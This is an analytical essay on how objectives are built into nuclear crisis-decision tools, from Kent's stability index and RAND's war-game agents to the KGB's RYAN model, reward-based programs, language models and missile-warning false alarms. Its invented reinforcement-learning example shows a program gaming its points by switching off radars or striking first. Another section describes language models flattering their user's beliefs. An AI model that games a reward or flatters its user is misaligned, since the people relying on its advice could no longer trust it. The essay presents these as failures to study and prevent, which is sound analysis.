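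Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would compare the loss from striking first with the expected loss from waiting, which is the loss from going second multiplied by the probability that the enemy attacks. Analysts had usually asked whether Soviet leaders would find a nuclear war worse than peace, but Kent thought this was the wrong comparison for a crisis, when leaders on both sides may fear that the other is about to attack. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, had already compared striking first with waiting, and Kent traces the idea to the strategist Thomas Schelling.

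The calculation starts with a first strike on the other side's submarines in port, bombers on the ground and missiles in silos. Both sides can then use their remaining weapons against what Kent calls the other's "value". For the Soviet Union, this included the population, war industries, the forces it could send to regional wars and the national leadership. A curve for each country converts the number of weapons used against it into the percentage of its value they would damage. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

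Each side's cost then has two parts:

cost = own damage + λ × (1 − opponent's damage)

Damage runs from 0 to 1. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a side minds leaving its opponent undamaged. Kent chose 0.3 because he expected each side to care more about limiting its own damage than about inflicting damage, though the method works with any value. If both sides lose 70 per cent of their value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. A side's cost is zero only if it escapes all damage and destroys its opponent completely, so war never scores better than peace.

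Kent and Thaler built the index by dividing each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second and multiplying the two ratios. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could strike first at no cost.

Two invented countries have identical forces. Whichever strikes first loses 60 per cent of its value and destroys 90 per cent of the other's. With λ at 0.3, the cost of striking first is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.63, and the cost of striking second is 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 1.02. For each country, the first cost divided by the second is about 0.62, and the index is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38.

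The ratio of 0.62 is the probability of an enemy attack at which waiting and striking first have the same expected loss, assuming that waiting brings no loss if the enemy does not attack. A leader who followed this rule would strike first if he thought the chance of an attack was above 62 per cent. With λ at 0 the threshold would be 67 per cent, and with λ at 1 it would be 54 per cent. Placing more weight on damaging the enemy therefore makes a first strike look reasonable on weaker evidence, even though the weapons and the warning are the same.

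Kent normally used the index to compare forces and did not intend it to advise a president during a crisis. He did not treat any single score as a measure of how stable the world was. He found, unexpectedly, that putting more submarines to sea in a crisis would make a first strike less tempting, because submarines are harder to destroy at sea, and that cutting the number of weapons could make a first strike more tempting if the remaining ones were easier to hit. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide missile defences directed against the other superpower would generally reduce stability.

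Even with a perfect measure of stability, a government would have to decide how much stability to give up for other aims, such as limiting damage to itself or protecting its allies. Kent acknowledges in his RAND memoir that efforts to limit damage to the United States would lower the index. The defence of American allies also depended partly on Soviet fear that an invasion of Europe would escalate beyond anyone's control, but first-strike stability reduced the pressure to escalate.

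### How a small weight changes the choice

An invented example with two options shows the effect of the weight, written here as w instead of λ. The tool prefers the option with the lower cost. Option X leads to damage of 0.10 to one's own side and leaves 0.8 of the opponent's value undamaged. Option Y leads to damage of 0.12 to one's own side and leaves 0.2 of the opponent's value undamaged.

| Weight w | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Preferred |
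|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | X |
| 0.02 | 0.116 | 0.124 | X |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Y |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.18 | Y |

The costs are equal when 0.10 + 0.8w = 0.12 + 0.2w, which gives w = 0.02 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.033. Above that weight, the tool chooses the option with 2 percentage points more damage at home and 60 points more damage to the enemy. If each country had 100 million people and value were measured by population alone, a tool with Kent's weight of 0.3 would choose 2 million more deaths at home in order to kill another 60 million people on the other side.

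That recommendation follows from a formula that penalises leaving enemy value undamaged. If whoever specified the formula regarded enemy deaths as a loss, it would include a penalty for damage to the opponent, and option X would win at every positive weight because it does less harm to both countries. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the formula rewards or penalises harm to enemy civilians before asking how large the weight is. The reviewer also needs to know what "value" includes, since a government might want to destroy the enemy's missile factories without wanting to kill the people who live near them.

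Canavan examined the same kind of weight at Los Alamos in *Variation of Strike Incentives with Damage Preferences*. He found that the cost of a first strike varied directly with each side's preferences, but the way each side divided its weapons among targets varied little. Two analysts could therefore produce almost the same attack plan but disagree about whether the attack was worth making.

### The dispute over explicit weights

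The main reason to write weights down is so that other people can inspect and dispute them. The think tank CNAS (2017) called on policymakers to develop systems for "mapping outcomes to measures of utility" to go with more precise forecasts. A fictional crisis in *AI In The Line Of Fire* illustrates why forecasts alone are not enough. A machine called Prometheus advises a president to carry out an underwater nuclear demonstration. It forecasts a 73.7 per cent chance of deterring the enemy, a 14.2 per cent risk of escalation and no civilian deaths. The president sees these forecasts but cannot tell why a 14.2 per cent risk is acceptable. With a stated weight, she could ask how high the risk would have to be before the advice changed.

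Leaders still make a trade-off when they leave the weights unstated. If the two numbers in the earlier example captured everything that mattered, a leader who chose option Y would be acting as if w were above 0.033. But a leader might choose Y for a reason the formula leaves out, such as a promise to an ally, so outsiders cannot always infer a leader's weights from the choice.

A common objection is that the numbers are more precise than the beliefs behind them. *Stability* (1958), an American paper on safeguards against surprise attack, conceded that the political and economic reasons for wanting to inflict damage are hard to evaluate numerically. No experiment could show that the right weight is 0.04 rather than 0.03, yet the choice between X and Y depends on which one is used.

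Officials can meet much of this objection by using a range of weights. If they agree only that the weight lies between 0.1 and 0.5, option Y ranks first throughout, so they don't need to agree on an exact number. If their range is 0.01 to 0.1, the ranking changes within it, and the tool has to show both rankings. Forecast errors make the point where the ranking changes less certain. If the damage to their own side under Y could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.13, the preferred option could change at any weight from 0.017 to 0.05.

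A range of weights does not help with values that people refuse to trade. Someone may believe that no military gain could justify deliberately killing the inhabitants of a city. Any finite weight on those deaths misrepresents that belief, because a large enough gain would outweigh them. If the weight is enormous, a tiny difference in the estimated chance of hitting the city would override everything else in the ranking.

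Explicit weights can also move responsibility from leaders to analysts. Kent chose 0.3, and a president who sees a ranking based on that number might never learn that someone chose it. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when an organisation spreads judgement among many people, "everyone is responsible, and no one is." They also expect departments to bargain for their own interests. An air force office, for instance, might press for a weight that favours bombers. Requiring a senior official to approve each weight would help, but only if there are few enough weights for the official to understand what each one does.

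A government has some reason to keep its exact weights secret, which complicates public scrutiny. An enemy that learned that a tool strongly penalised civilian deaths could move its missile launchers into cities. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict this kind of response to better targeting. The government could still publish whose deaths count and let legislators with security clearances examine the weights.

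On balance, a tool that ranks options should have explicit weights, because a tool without them makes the same trade-offs in a way nobody can check. The objections to explicit weights are good reasons to use ranges instead of single numbers, to have an elected leader approve the most important choices, and to keep absolute prohibitions out of the weighting.

### Legal limits as constraints

Goldfarb and Lindsay include "negative limits" as well as positive objectives in their account of a military utility function. A limit can work as a constraint, which removes an option before the ranking begins. Suppose two options score 90 and 70 on military objectives, and the higher-scoring one works by destroying a city to break the population's will. A 15-point penalty for attacking civilians would still leave that option first, with 75, whereas a constraint would remove it.

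The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains a rule of this type, which forbids attacks directed at civilians, whatever the military gain. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its 2013 nuclear guidance ruled out intentionally targeting civilian populations. An option designed to kill a fifth of a country's people would break that rule. Kent's formula would give the same option a higher score for the damage it does, so a tool that used the formula would need to apply the legal rule first.

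Proportionality is harder to turn into a constraint. It forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A lawyer has to weigh the harm against the advantage, and two lawyers may disagree about the same strike. *AI In The Line Of Fire* argues that the law cannot fully replace a statement of values, because even a single government may interpret the law in several ways. A program can record the lawyer's decision as a pass or a fail, but it should also record the facts behind it in case they change. For example, approval for a strike on a remote missile base may no longer hold if refugees have moved into the area.

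In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. A specifier who programs an exception for national survival therefore has to define survival, and a definition that includes the survival of the regime would permit far more than one limited to the population. If every option fails the legal test, the tool should report this to the leader and leave the limits unchanged.

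## Putting the objective into a machine

Once officials have decided which outcomes matter and how much, a programmer has to express that decision in a form a machine can use. The programmer can write rules for each situation, calculate a weighted score, train a program to collect as much reward as possible, or give instructions to a trained language model. Each form tends to go wrong differently, so the choice affects the advice.

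| Form | Where the objective sits | Who can read it | How people change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Spread across many if-then statements | Experts, though they may have to infer the overall aim | Rewrite individual rules | A situation arises that the rules don't fit |
| Weighted score | In the factors, their weights and the danger level | Anyone with access to the list | Change a factor, weight or level | The score moves for a reason unrelated to the danger |
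| Reward | In the training formula and the behaviour it produces | Programmers can read the formula but not easily what the program has learned | Change the formula and train again | The program earns points in a way that defeats the purpose |
| Language model | Across the instructions, documents, option list and earlier training | Operators can read the instructions but not the effects of training | Edit the instructions, retrain the model or replace it | The model fills a gap with a preference nobody chose |

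### Rules: RAND's Red and Blue agents

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised both main methods of American strategic analysis. War games with human teams captured politics and behaviour but could not be repeated exactly, while computer models were repeatable but left out behaviour. RAND set up its Strategy Assessment Center to combine the two. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) explains that the center's system replaced the human teams with programs. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States, while other programs represented third countries and simulated the fighting. RAND built the agents for research and training, not to advise a president in a real crisis.

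Each agent was structured like a chain of command. In the American version, the national level stood for the president and the National Security Council. It examined the world situation, chose a war plan, and set limits on the use of nuclear weapons and on how much the commanders below could decide for themselves. A global level, similar to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, coordinated the regions at war. Below it, one level coordinated regions with several theatres, such as Europe, and another ran the campaign in a single theatre, such as Central Europe. If events no longer fitted a theatre's plan, the program at that level requested guidance from the level above.

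The national level consisted of a large number of rules. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, give this simple example:

"If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv"

Under this rule, a Soviet leadership treats NATO mobilisation as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. A programmer could make the leadership more fearful by changing the rule to treat mobilisation as warning of nuclear attack. The rule affects how readily the program escalates, even though it looks like a factual classification.

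RAND created a programming language close to English so that analysts with little programming experience could read and change the rules. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) also describes the rules for the military levels as statements that people could read and a computer could run. But Davis and colleagues left the goal of national survival implicit, because a president would be unlikely to open a meeting by reviewing its importance. A reviewer could therefore read every rule and still have to work out their overall aim.

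They also rejected weighted sums as the main way to assess a war. Suppose Soviet forces are advancing on every front, but more slowly and with heavier losses than planned. A weighted sum could combine ground gained with losses suffered, but leaders would also want to consider details it leaves out, such as a report that the enemy is about to collapse. RAND's rules instead combined many measures into broad judgements about the war's status, prospects and risks. These judgements still involved trade-offs, as Davis and colleagues acknowledged, but the trade-offs were spread across the rules.

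The program assessed the situation, updated its assumptions about the opponent and projected what would happen if nothing changed. It then decided how far to escalate, what to aim for and which strategy to use, and chose a plan from a fixed list. Before adopting the plan, it ran a "look-ahead", a simulation of the next several days. If the plan failed, the program tried other strategies, then other objectives and finally other levels of escalation. If nothing on the list passed, it could end the exercise with a message that no plan was suitable. A crisis tool also needs to be able to report that no option is acceptable, because users can mistake the top option on a list for a recommendation even when every option is unacceptable.

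The look-ahead used the program's own model of the opponent, which could be wrong. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) considered such mistakes crucial to understanding escalation. For example, the Red Agent could choose to invade because its model predicted a timid American response, and then face a Blue Agent that fought back.

### Different leaders, different rules

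Nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would behave in a nuclear war, so RAND built several versions of each, which it called "Ivans" and "Sams". Before writing the rules, an analyst wrote a short essay on a leader's world view and temperament, then filled in a checklist, sketched the decisions the leader might face and listed some guiding principles.

One version, Ivan K, represented a leader who was somewhat aggressive and contemptuous of the United States. He strongly wanted to avoid nuclear war but would fight one if he believed it was inevitable. Sam 5 represented an American leader who would use a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and restore deterrence, and would regard general tactical nuclear war as a failure of that strategy. Shukiar mentions another possible Sam that would avoid nuclear war at all costs.

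The checklist included priorities for when principles clashed, and a single priority could determine whether the leader saw a nuclear option at all. Suppose a Sam is committed to defending an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary, but also has a policy of never using them first. If the ally is losing a conventional war and the commitment has the higher priority, the agent tests a nuclear plan. If the no-first-use policy has the higher priority, it looks for conventional alternatives.

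One specialist who reviewed Ivan K called him "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader in a crisis, while others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues concluded that the subject had no experts, "only specialists with varied opinions". The specialists' disagreement is a good reason to run the same plan against several opponents. If a demonstration strike ended the war against three Ivans but led to general nuclear war against a fourth, a leader would need to know which assumption about the enemy changed the outcome.

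Paul Davis, who directed the work, described what he had learned in a 1988 talk, *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents in the RAND Strategy Assessment* (Davis, 1989). He reported that the rigour needed to build a model could change people's basic views about escalation, and gave the example of flexible response, NATO's policy of keeping military options short of all-out nuclear war. He also found that results in Central Europe depended critically on the Soviet side's strategy. Most combat simulations buried that strategy in their databases, whereas the Red Agents let analysts vary it. Davis thought the agents had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential".

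These lessons support writing rules down to expose disagreements, but they do not show that the agents predicted what real leaders would do. Davis and colleagues accepted that nobody could validate the agents in the usual sense. They proposed judging the agents by whether they usually performed as well as the human control teams in war games, accounted for the factors experienced people thought important, and helped analysts think.

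The rules also covered a limited range of conflicts. Most of the early work assumed that war would begin with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. The framework dealt poorly with a war in which both superpowers sent forces to support rival sides in a Middle Eastern dispute, because each could reasonably believe it was reacting to the other's aggression. Davis and colleagues suggested programming the system to warn users when a case fell outside its range. Otherwise, it could give confident advice about an accidental war using rules written for a deliberate invasion.

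### A score: the KGB's RYAN model

Around the same time, the KGB was using a weighted score to judge the danger of an American attack. The score supported Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an originally top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Security Archive won the report's release in October 2015 after a 12-year fight, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

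The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. It reportedly contained 40,000 weighted elements based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The advisory board had no access to the individual elements or their weights.

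The model set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. The KGB's specialists believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and have a desirable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical level, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45.

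An invented example shows how much the overall score depended on the weights. Suppose the Soviet Union scores 60 for military strength, 30 for its economy and 30 for political influence, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overall score is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 45. If an analyst moves 0.2 of the weight from military strength to the economy, the score becomes 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 39, which is below the danger level, although only the weights have changed.

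The score also rested on the premise that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore bring the warning closer even though it gave Washington no new reason to attack. Better data would not have corrected this error, because users could still have misread accurate evidence of Soviet weakness as a sign that the United States would attack. The advisory board thought an accurate model would have shown that Soviet forces were highly vulnerable to a surprise attack, with only about a quarter of the warheads they needed for their wartime objectives still deliverable afterwards.

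The model's influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent its results monthly to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The board suspected that a numerical model appealed to Politburo members because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The 1997 CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum* says the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate used a computer program to prepare an estimate in early 1981, as the war scare began. In 1988, American analysts thought the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

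The evidence is less clear on how close the score came to triggering an attack. According to the board's summary, the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. A partly censored passage refers to such an attack within a few weeks of the rating falling below 40. A separate CIA paper argues that Soviet leaders wanted RYAN data more for pre-emption than for retaliation. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently was not tied to military operational plans. An American intelligence estimate from 1987 judged that top Soviet leaders did not regard a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. There is good evidence that the KGB took the score seriously, but it does not show that a rating below 40 would have started a war.

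The board also criticised American analysts for settling on one explanation of Soviet behaviour. It wanted them to give each explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This would also have improved the KGB's model, whose single number for relative strength measured neither how likely an attack was nor how dangerous it would be to prepare for one that was not coming.

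### Reward: winning points and losing the war

Designers can also let a program learn what to do through reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, often in a simulation, receives points for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Reward misspecification occurs when the points encourage something other than what the designers want.

Suppose designers want a program to protect a country from missile attack without starting a war or giving up what the country is defending. They train it on a simulated crisis of 100 days and award it 10 points for each day the early-warning network reports no enemy launch. The table gives invented results for four ways of behaving and for two attempts to fix the scoring formula.

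| Behaviour | Days with a launch | Days with a reported launch | Points for days without reports | Points for days without launches | The same, minus 10,000 for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 4 | 4 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| Switch off the radars | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Strike first with nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −9,000 |
| Concede everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

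Negotiation scores lowest under the original formula. The program scores higher by switching off the radars, because it loses no points for undetected missiles. Counting actual launches instead of detected ones removes that advantage, but a nuclear first strike still gets full marks because it destroys the enemy's missiles. If striking first is also penalised, surrender scores highest, because the formula gives no value to what the country was defending. The designers would then have to decide how bad each concession is to fix this, a judgement they left out of the original formula.

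In each case, the program works exactly as its designers built it. More training would make the problem worse because the program would find high-scoring behaviour more reliably. Tests can miss the problem. If the simulator does not let the program switch off the radars, the original formula may appear to work until someone connects the program to equipment it can control.

A reviewer cannot tell what the program has learned from the formula alone. If every simulated enemy backs down when threatened, the program may learn to make threats, and it may keep making them against an enemy who would fight. The learned behaviour may be stored in millions of numbers that no reviewer can read as a statement of aims. Changing the formula means training the program again and repeating the tests.

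A program that searches for ways to meet a fixed goal can add steps nobody requested. *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Steeb and Gillogly, 1983) describes a planned Red Agent that considers a worldwide strike on American military targets, with the goal of keeping American retaliation below a set level. A launch under attack would partly defeat that goal, so if the agent's model of the United States predicts one, the search might add an operation to blind American early-warning systems. Blinding the sensors serves the stated goal, so this is not reward misspecification. But if someone used the same method to plan a strike meant to look limited, blinding the enemy could make the strike look like the start of an all-out attack. A goal that mentions only retaliation would not steer the search away from this.

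### Language models: an objective in several places

Developers train a language model to predict text and then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Its recommendations in a crisis depend on that training and on everything the operator gives it.

Suppose an enemy has sunk a warship and an officer asks a model for advice. If the officer tells the model to act as an adviser to a head of government, it may give weight to allies, public opinion and a negotiated end. If the officer tells it to act as a commander responsible for restoring deterrence, the prompt has made deterrence the aim. The officer may also supply a chapter of military doctrine on regaining the initiative but leave out the next one, on controlling escalation. If the officer then asks the model to rank a blockade, an attack on a port and a nuclear demonstration, the model cannot rank a ceasefire first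 because it is not on the list.

Each of these choices affects what the model favours, and its training affects how it handles whatever they leave unspecified. The prompt may tell the model to protect civilians and defend the ally without saying how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to defend the ally. The model can still rank one option first, and that ranking implies an answer. Together, the prompt, role, doctrine, option list and training act as an objective that nobody has written down in full.

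RAND's essay on Ivan K described a leader in ordinary prose, as a prompt might, but Davis and colleagues pointed out that it did not mention his attitude to war at sea. To make Ivan K act at sea, an analyst would have had to write rules for it, and so would have noticed the gap. A language model given the same essay could produce a fluent naval strategy straight away, and a reader might not notice that the essay contained no basis for it.

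Asking the model to explain its aims only partly solves the problem. The explanation may reveal an assumption that the officer can correct, but it is also generated text and may not describe what determined the ranking. Changing one part of the instructions at a time is more informative. If the model ranks a blockade first when assigned the role of adviser but the port attack first when assigned the role of commander, the ranking depends on the role.

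An operator can change a prompt in seconds, which is convenient but makes the tool harder to control. Two officers who word their prompts differently may give the same model different objectives. A company can also replace the model behind an unchanged prompt, which may alter the advice without any decision by the military. Anyone who approves such a tool therefore needs to approve a particular model together with its instructions and documents, and keep a record of all three.

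Training a model on human ratings can give it an unwanted objective. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to support its user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. This is a form of reward misspecification. If an officer writes that the enemy is clearly preparing to attack, the model may list reasons to believe it, whereas a good adviser would look for evidence against it.

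### Tools that draft scenarios and options

Generative tools can also write the options and the future scenarios people use to judge them. The American software company Palantir promotes a platform that combines data streams with language models to improve commanders' awareness of a situation. The political scientists Holmes and Wheeler expect unemotional analysis by AI to help leaders in nuclear crises understand an adversary and find more room for restraint. For example, a tool might suggest that an adversary moved its missiles to protect them from attack, and draft a message offering a mutual pause.

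Critics fear that these tools will lead people to confuse forecasting with foresight. A forecast estimates how likely an event is, whereas foresight explores possible futures so that people can prepare for surprises. A model can write a vivid account of a very unlikely war, and readers may treat it as a prediction because it is polished. If many such accounts end in nuclear use, planners may start to see that ending as normal. A tool may also turn ambiguous troop movements into a confident story about hostile intent. If both sides act on such stories, each side's preparations will seem to confirm the other's fears.

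The warning is plausible, but it relies on fictional scenarios and research into older intelligence failures, which cannot show how often the harm would occur. The hope that AI will encourage restraint is also untested in a real nuclear crisis. What people ask the tool to produce probably determines which effect is stronger. If they ask for the ten most dangerous things an enemy could do, the tool will list ten dangerous scenarios, even if the enemy's plans are peaceful. Asking also for defensive explanations of the enemy's actions and ways to end the crisis would give a leader a fairer range of possibilities.

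A future system could combine several of these forms. A language model might draft six options, a set of rules might remove two that break legal limits, and a weighted score might rank the other four. Even if the weights were public and an elected leader had approved every one, they would have no effect on a ceasefire proposal that the language model never drafted. To find out why one option came first, a reviewer therefore has to start with how the list was made. The safest arrangement is for people to set a minimum list in advance, including waiting, negotiating and stopping, and to let the model add to that list but never remove anything from it.

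## Calculating from a warning to a recommendation

To choose between waiting and launching after a missile warning, a tool has to estimate the probability that the attack is real and then work out whether that probability is high enough to justify launching. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

### What one alarm proves

Suppose that before any sensor has reported, the chance of an attack in the next hour is 1 in 10,000. This is the prior probability. A satellite then gives an alarm. It detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of hours without an attack.

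In a million such hours there would be 100 attacks, and the satellite would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet hours. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real, or 9 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

probability of attack after an alarm = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

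The alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack by a factor of 900. But attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real ones by ten to one.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. A chance of 1 in 10,000 every hour would mean an attack about every 14 months, so that prior suits only a severe crisis. If the peacetime chance is 1 in 10 million, the same alarm leaves the probability of an attack at about 1 in 10,000. No sensor can supply the prior, so somebody has to estimate it. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* builds a similar test from prior, detection and false-alarm probabilities, and draws on data about combat deaths in past wars. None of those wars included a nuclear exchange, so any prior for one is partly a judgement.

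### Two sensors with a shared fault

Suppose a radar with the same error rates also gives an alarm. If the two sensors' errors are independent, they will both give a false alarm in only one quiet hour in a million, and they will both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. The probability that a double alarm is real is therefore 98 in 99, or about 99 per cent.

But half of each sensor's false alarms might come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in the software that processes their signals. This would produce 500 false double alarms in a million hours, so only 98 of 598 double alarms, or 16 per cent, would be real. Testing each sensor on its own would not reveal the problem, because each would still detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet hours.

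| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Real double alarms per million hours | False double alarms per million hours | Probability that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 1 | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 98 | 11 | 90 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 98 | 101 | 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 98 | 500 | 16 per cent |

A third sensor would not help if the same fault triggered it too. It would detect almost all the same attacks and repeat the same 500 false alarms, so the probability would stay at about 16 per cent.

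Checking for shared causes is therefore the most important test of a warning calculation. Two AI programs trained on the same recordings of missile launches may both mistake the same unusual reflection for a launch. Two different kinds of sensors may send their data through one computer. A reviewer has to trace each alarm back to its source and find every point where the paths meet.

Even modest doubt about whether the errors are independent changes the result. If a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that they are independent but sees a 10 per cent chance that half of them have a common cause, the average number of false double alarms rises to about 51 per million hours, and the probability that the attack is real falls from 99 to 66 per cent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this kind of doubt as a separate problem, because analysts may have little evidence for estimating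 the probabilities.

### The false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland sent signals to NORAD, the North American air-defence command, indicating a massive Soviet attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the system's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the rising moon. According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The 99.9 per cent figure could not account for a source of error that the designers had overlooked, and a second radar of the same design facing the same way would probably have made the same mistake.

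On 9 November 1979, simulated data showing a large Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. The attack appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Borning attributes the error to someone connecting a computer running a test tape to the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes the story of a wrong tape. It reports that software under test moved "inexplicably" into the live display and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

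Three command posts saw the same apparent attack, but their agreement added no evidence because they were all looking at the same data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, staff found the error by checking with the radar sites, which were not detecting any missiles. A program that checked only whether the data looked like an attack might have accepted the warning as real, since the data were meant to simulate an attack.

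The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in a machine that prepared these messages, and it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

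Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The command posts were receiving different numbers, the launches followed no logical pattern, and the displays fed directly by the satellites and radars showed nothing. The fault was downstream of the sensors, so adding more sensors to the same message line would not have prevented it. Three days later the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. According to a declassified memo at the National Security Archive, NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which removed the suspected shared cause. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts.

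Hart and Goldwater's figures give a rough idea of real error rates. In 1979, American officers held 78 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America, about one every 112 hours. They held another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, and none was an attack. The invented false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 quiet hours falls between the rates for the two levels.

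| Date | Cause of the threat assessment conference |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar detected part of an old rocket about to fall from orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training, and one seemed to follow an unusual path |
| 3 June 1980 | A chip failed in a machine that prepared messages |

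Two of the four cases began in computers that supplied several command posts at once, and in both, checking the sensors by a separate route exposed the error. Four cases are too few to estimate how often causes are shared, but they make the invented figure of half look less extreme.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, and Borning agreed. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive, he points out that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with a false alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. The Soviet training launch in March came less than three months before the chip failed, so such a coincidence was possible.

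Some of the remedies were simple. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, describes a separate site for testing software, which would keep test data out of the live system. This would remove one shared cause of false events but leave others. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, later testimony on the same computers, found that false events had not stopped.

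### When launching is better than waiting

Whether to launch also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. G is the gain from launching before impact, compared with waiting, if it is real. L is the loss from launching, compared with waiting, if the alarm is false. The expected gain from launching is p × G, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Launching is favoured when the gain is larger, which means when

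p > L ÷ (L + G)

Suppose G is 5 and L is 100, measured in millions of lives. The threshold is 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2 per cent. If L is 1,000, it rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,005, or 99.5 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability of attack | Advice if L is 100 | Advice if L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9 per cent | Wait | Wait |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms share a cause | 16 per cent | Wait | Wait |
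| Two alarms, a 10 per cent chance that half share a cause | 66 per cent | Wait | Wait |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 99 per cent | Launch | Wait |

At 99 per cent, launching has an expected gain of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. If L is 100, the expected loss is 1, so the tool recommends launching. If L is 1,000, the expected loss is 10, so it recommends waiting. The sensor data are the same in both cases. The difference could come entirely from an earlier decision about whose deaths to count, because including famine in other countries could easily raise L from 100 million lives to a billion. A tool that used the 99.9 per cent certainty of 1960 without adjusting it would have recommended launching with either value of L.

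G depends on what would be lost by waiting. American planners wanted to strike quickly because they regarded Soviet missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets (National Security Archive, 2019). A quick strike might destroy weapons before the enemy fired them. Another reason to act quickly, according to Borning, is that accurate enemy missiles threaten land-based missiles in their silos. If those missiles are a country's only means of retaliation, it could lose them all by waiting.

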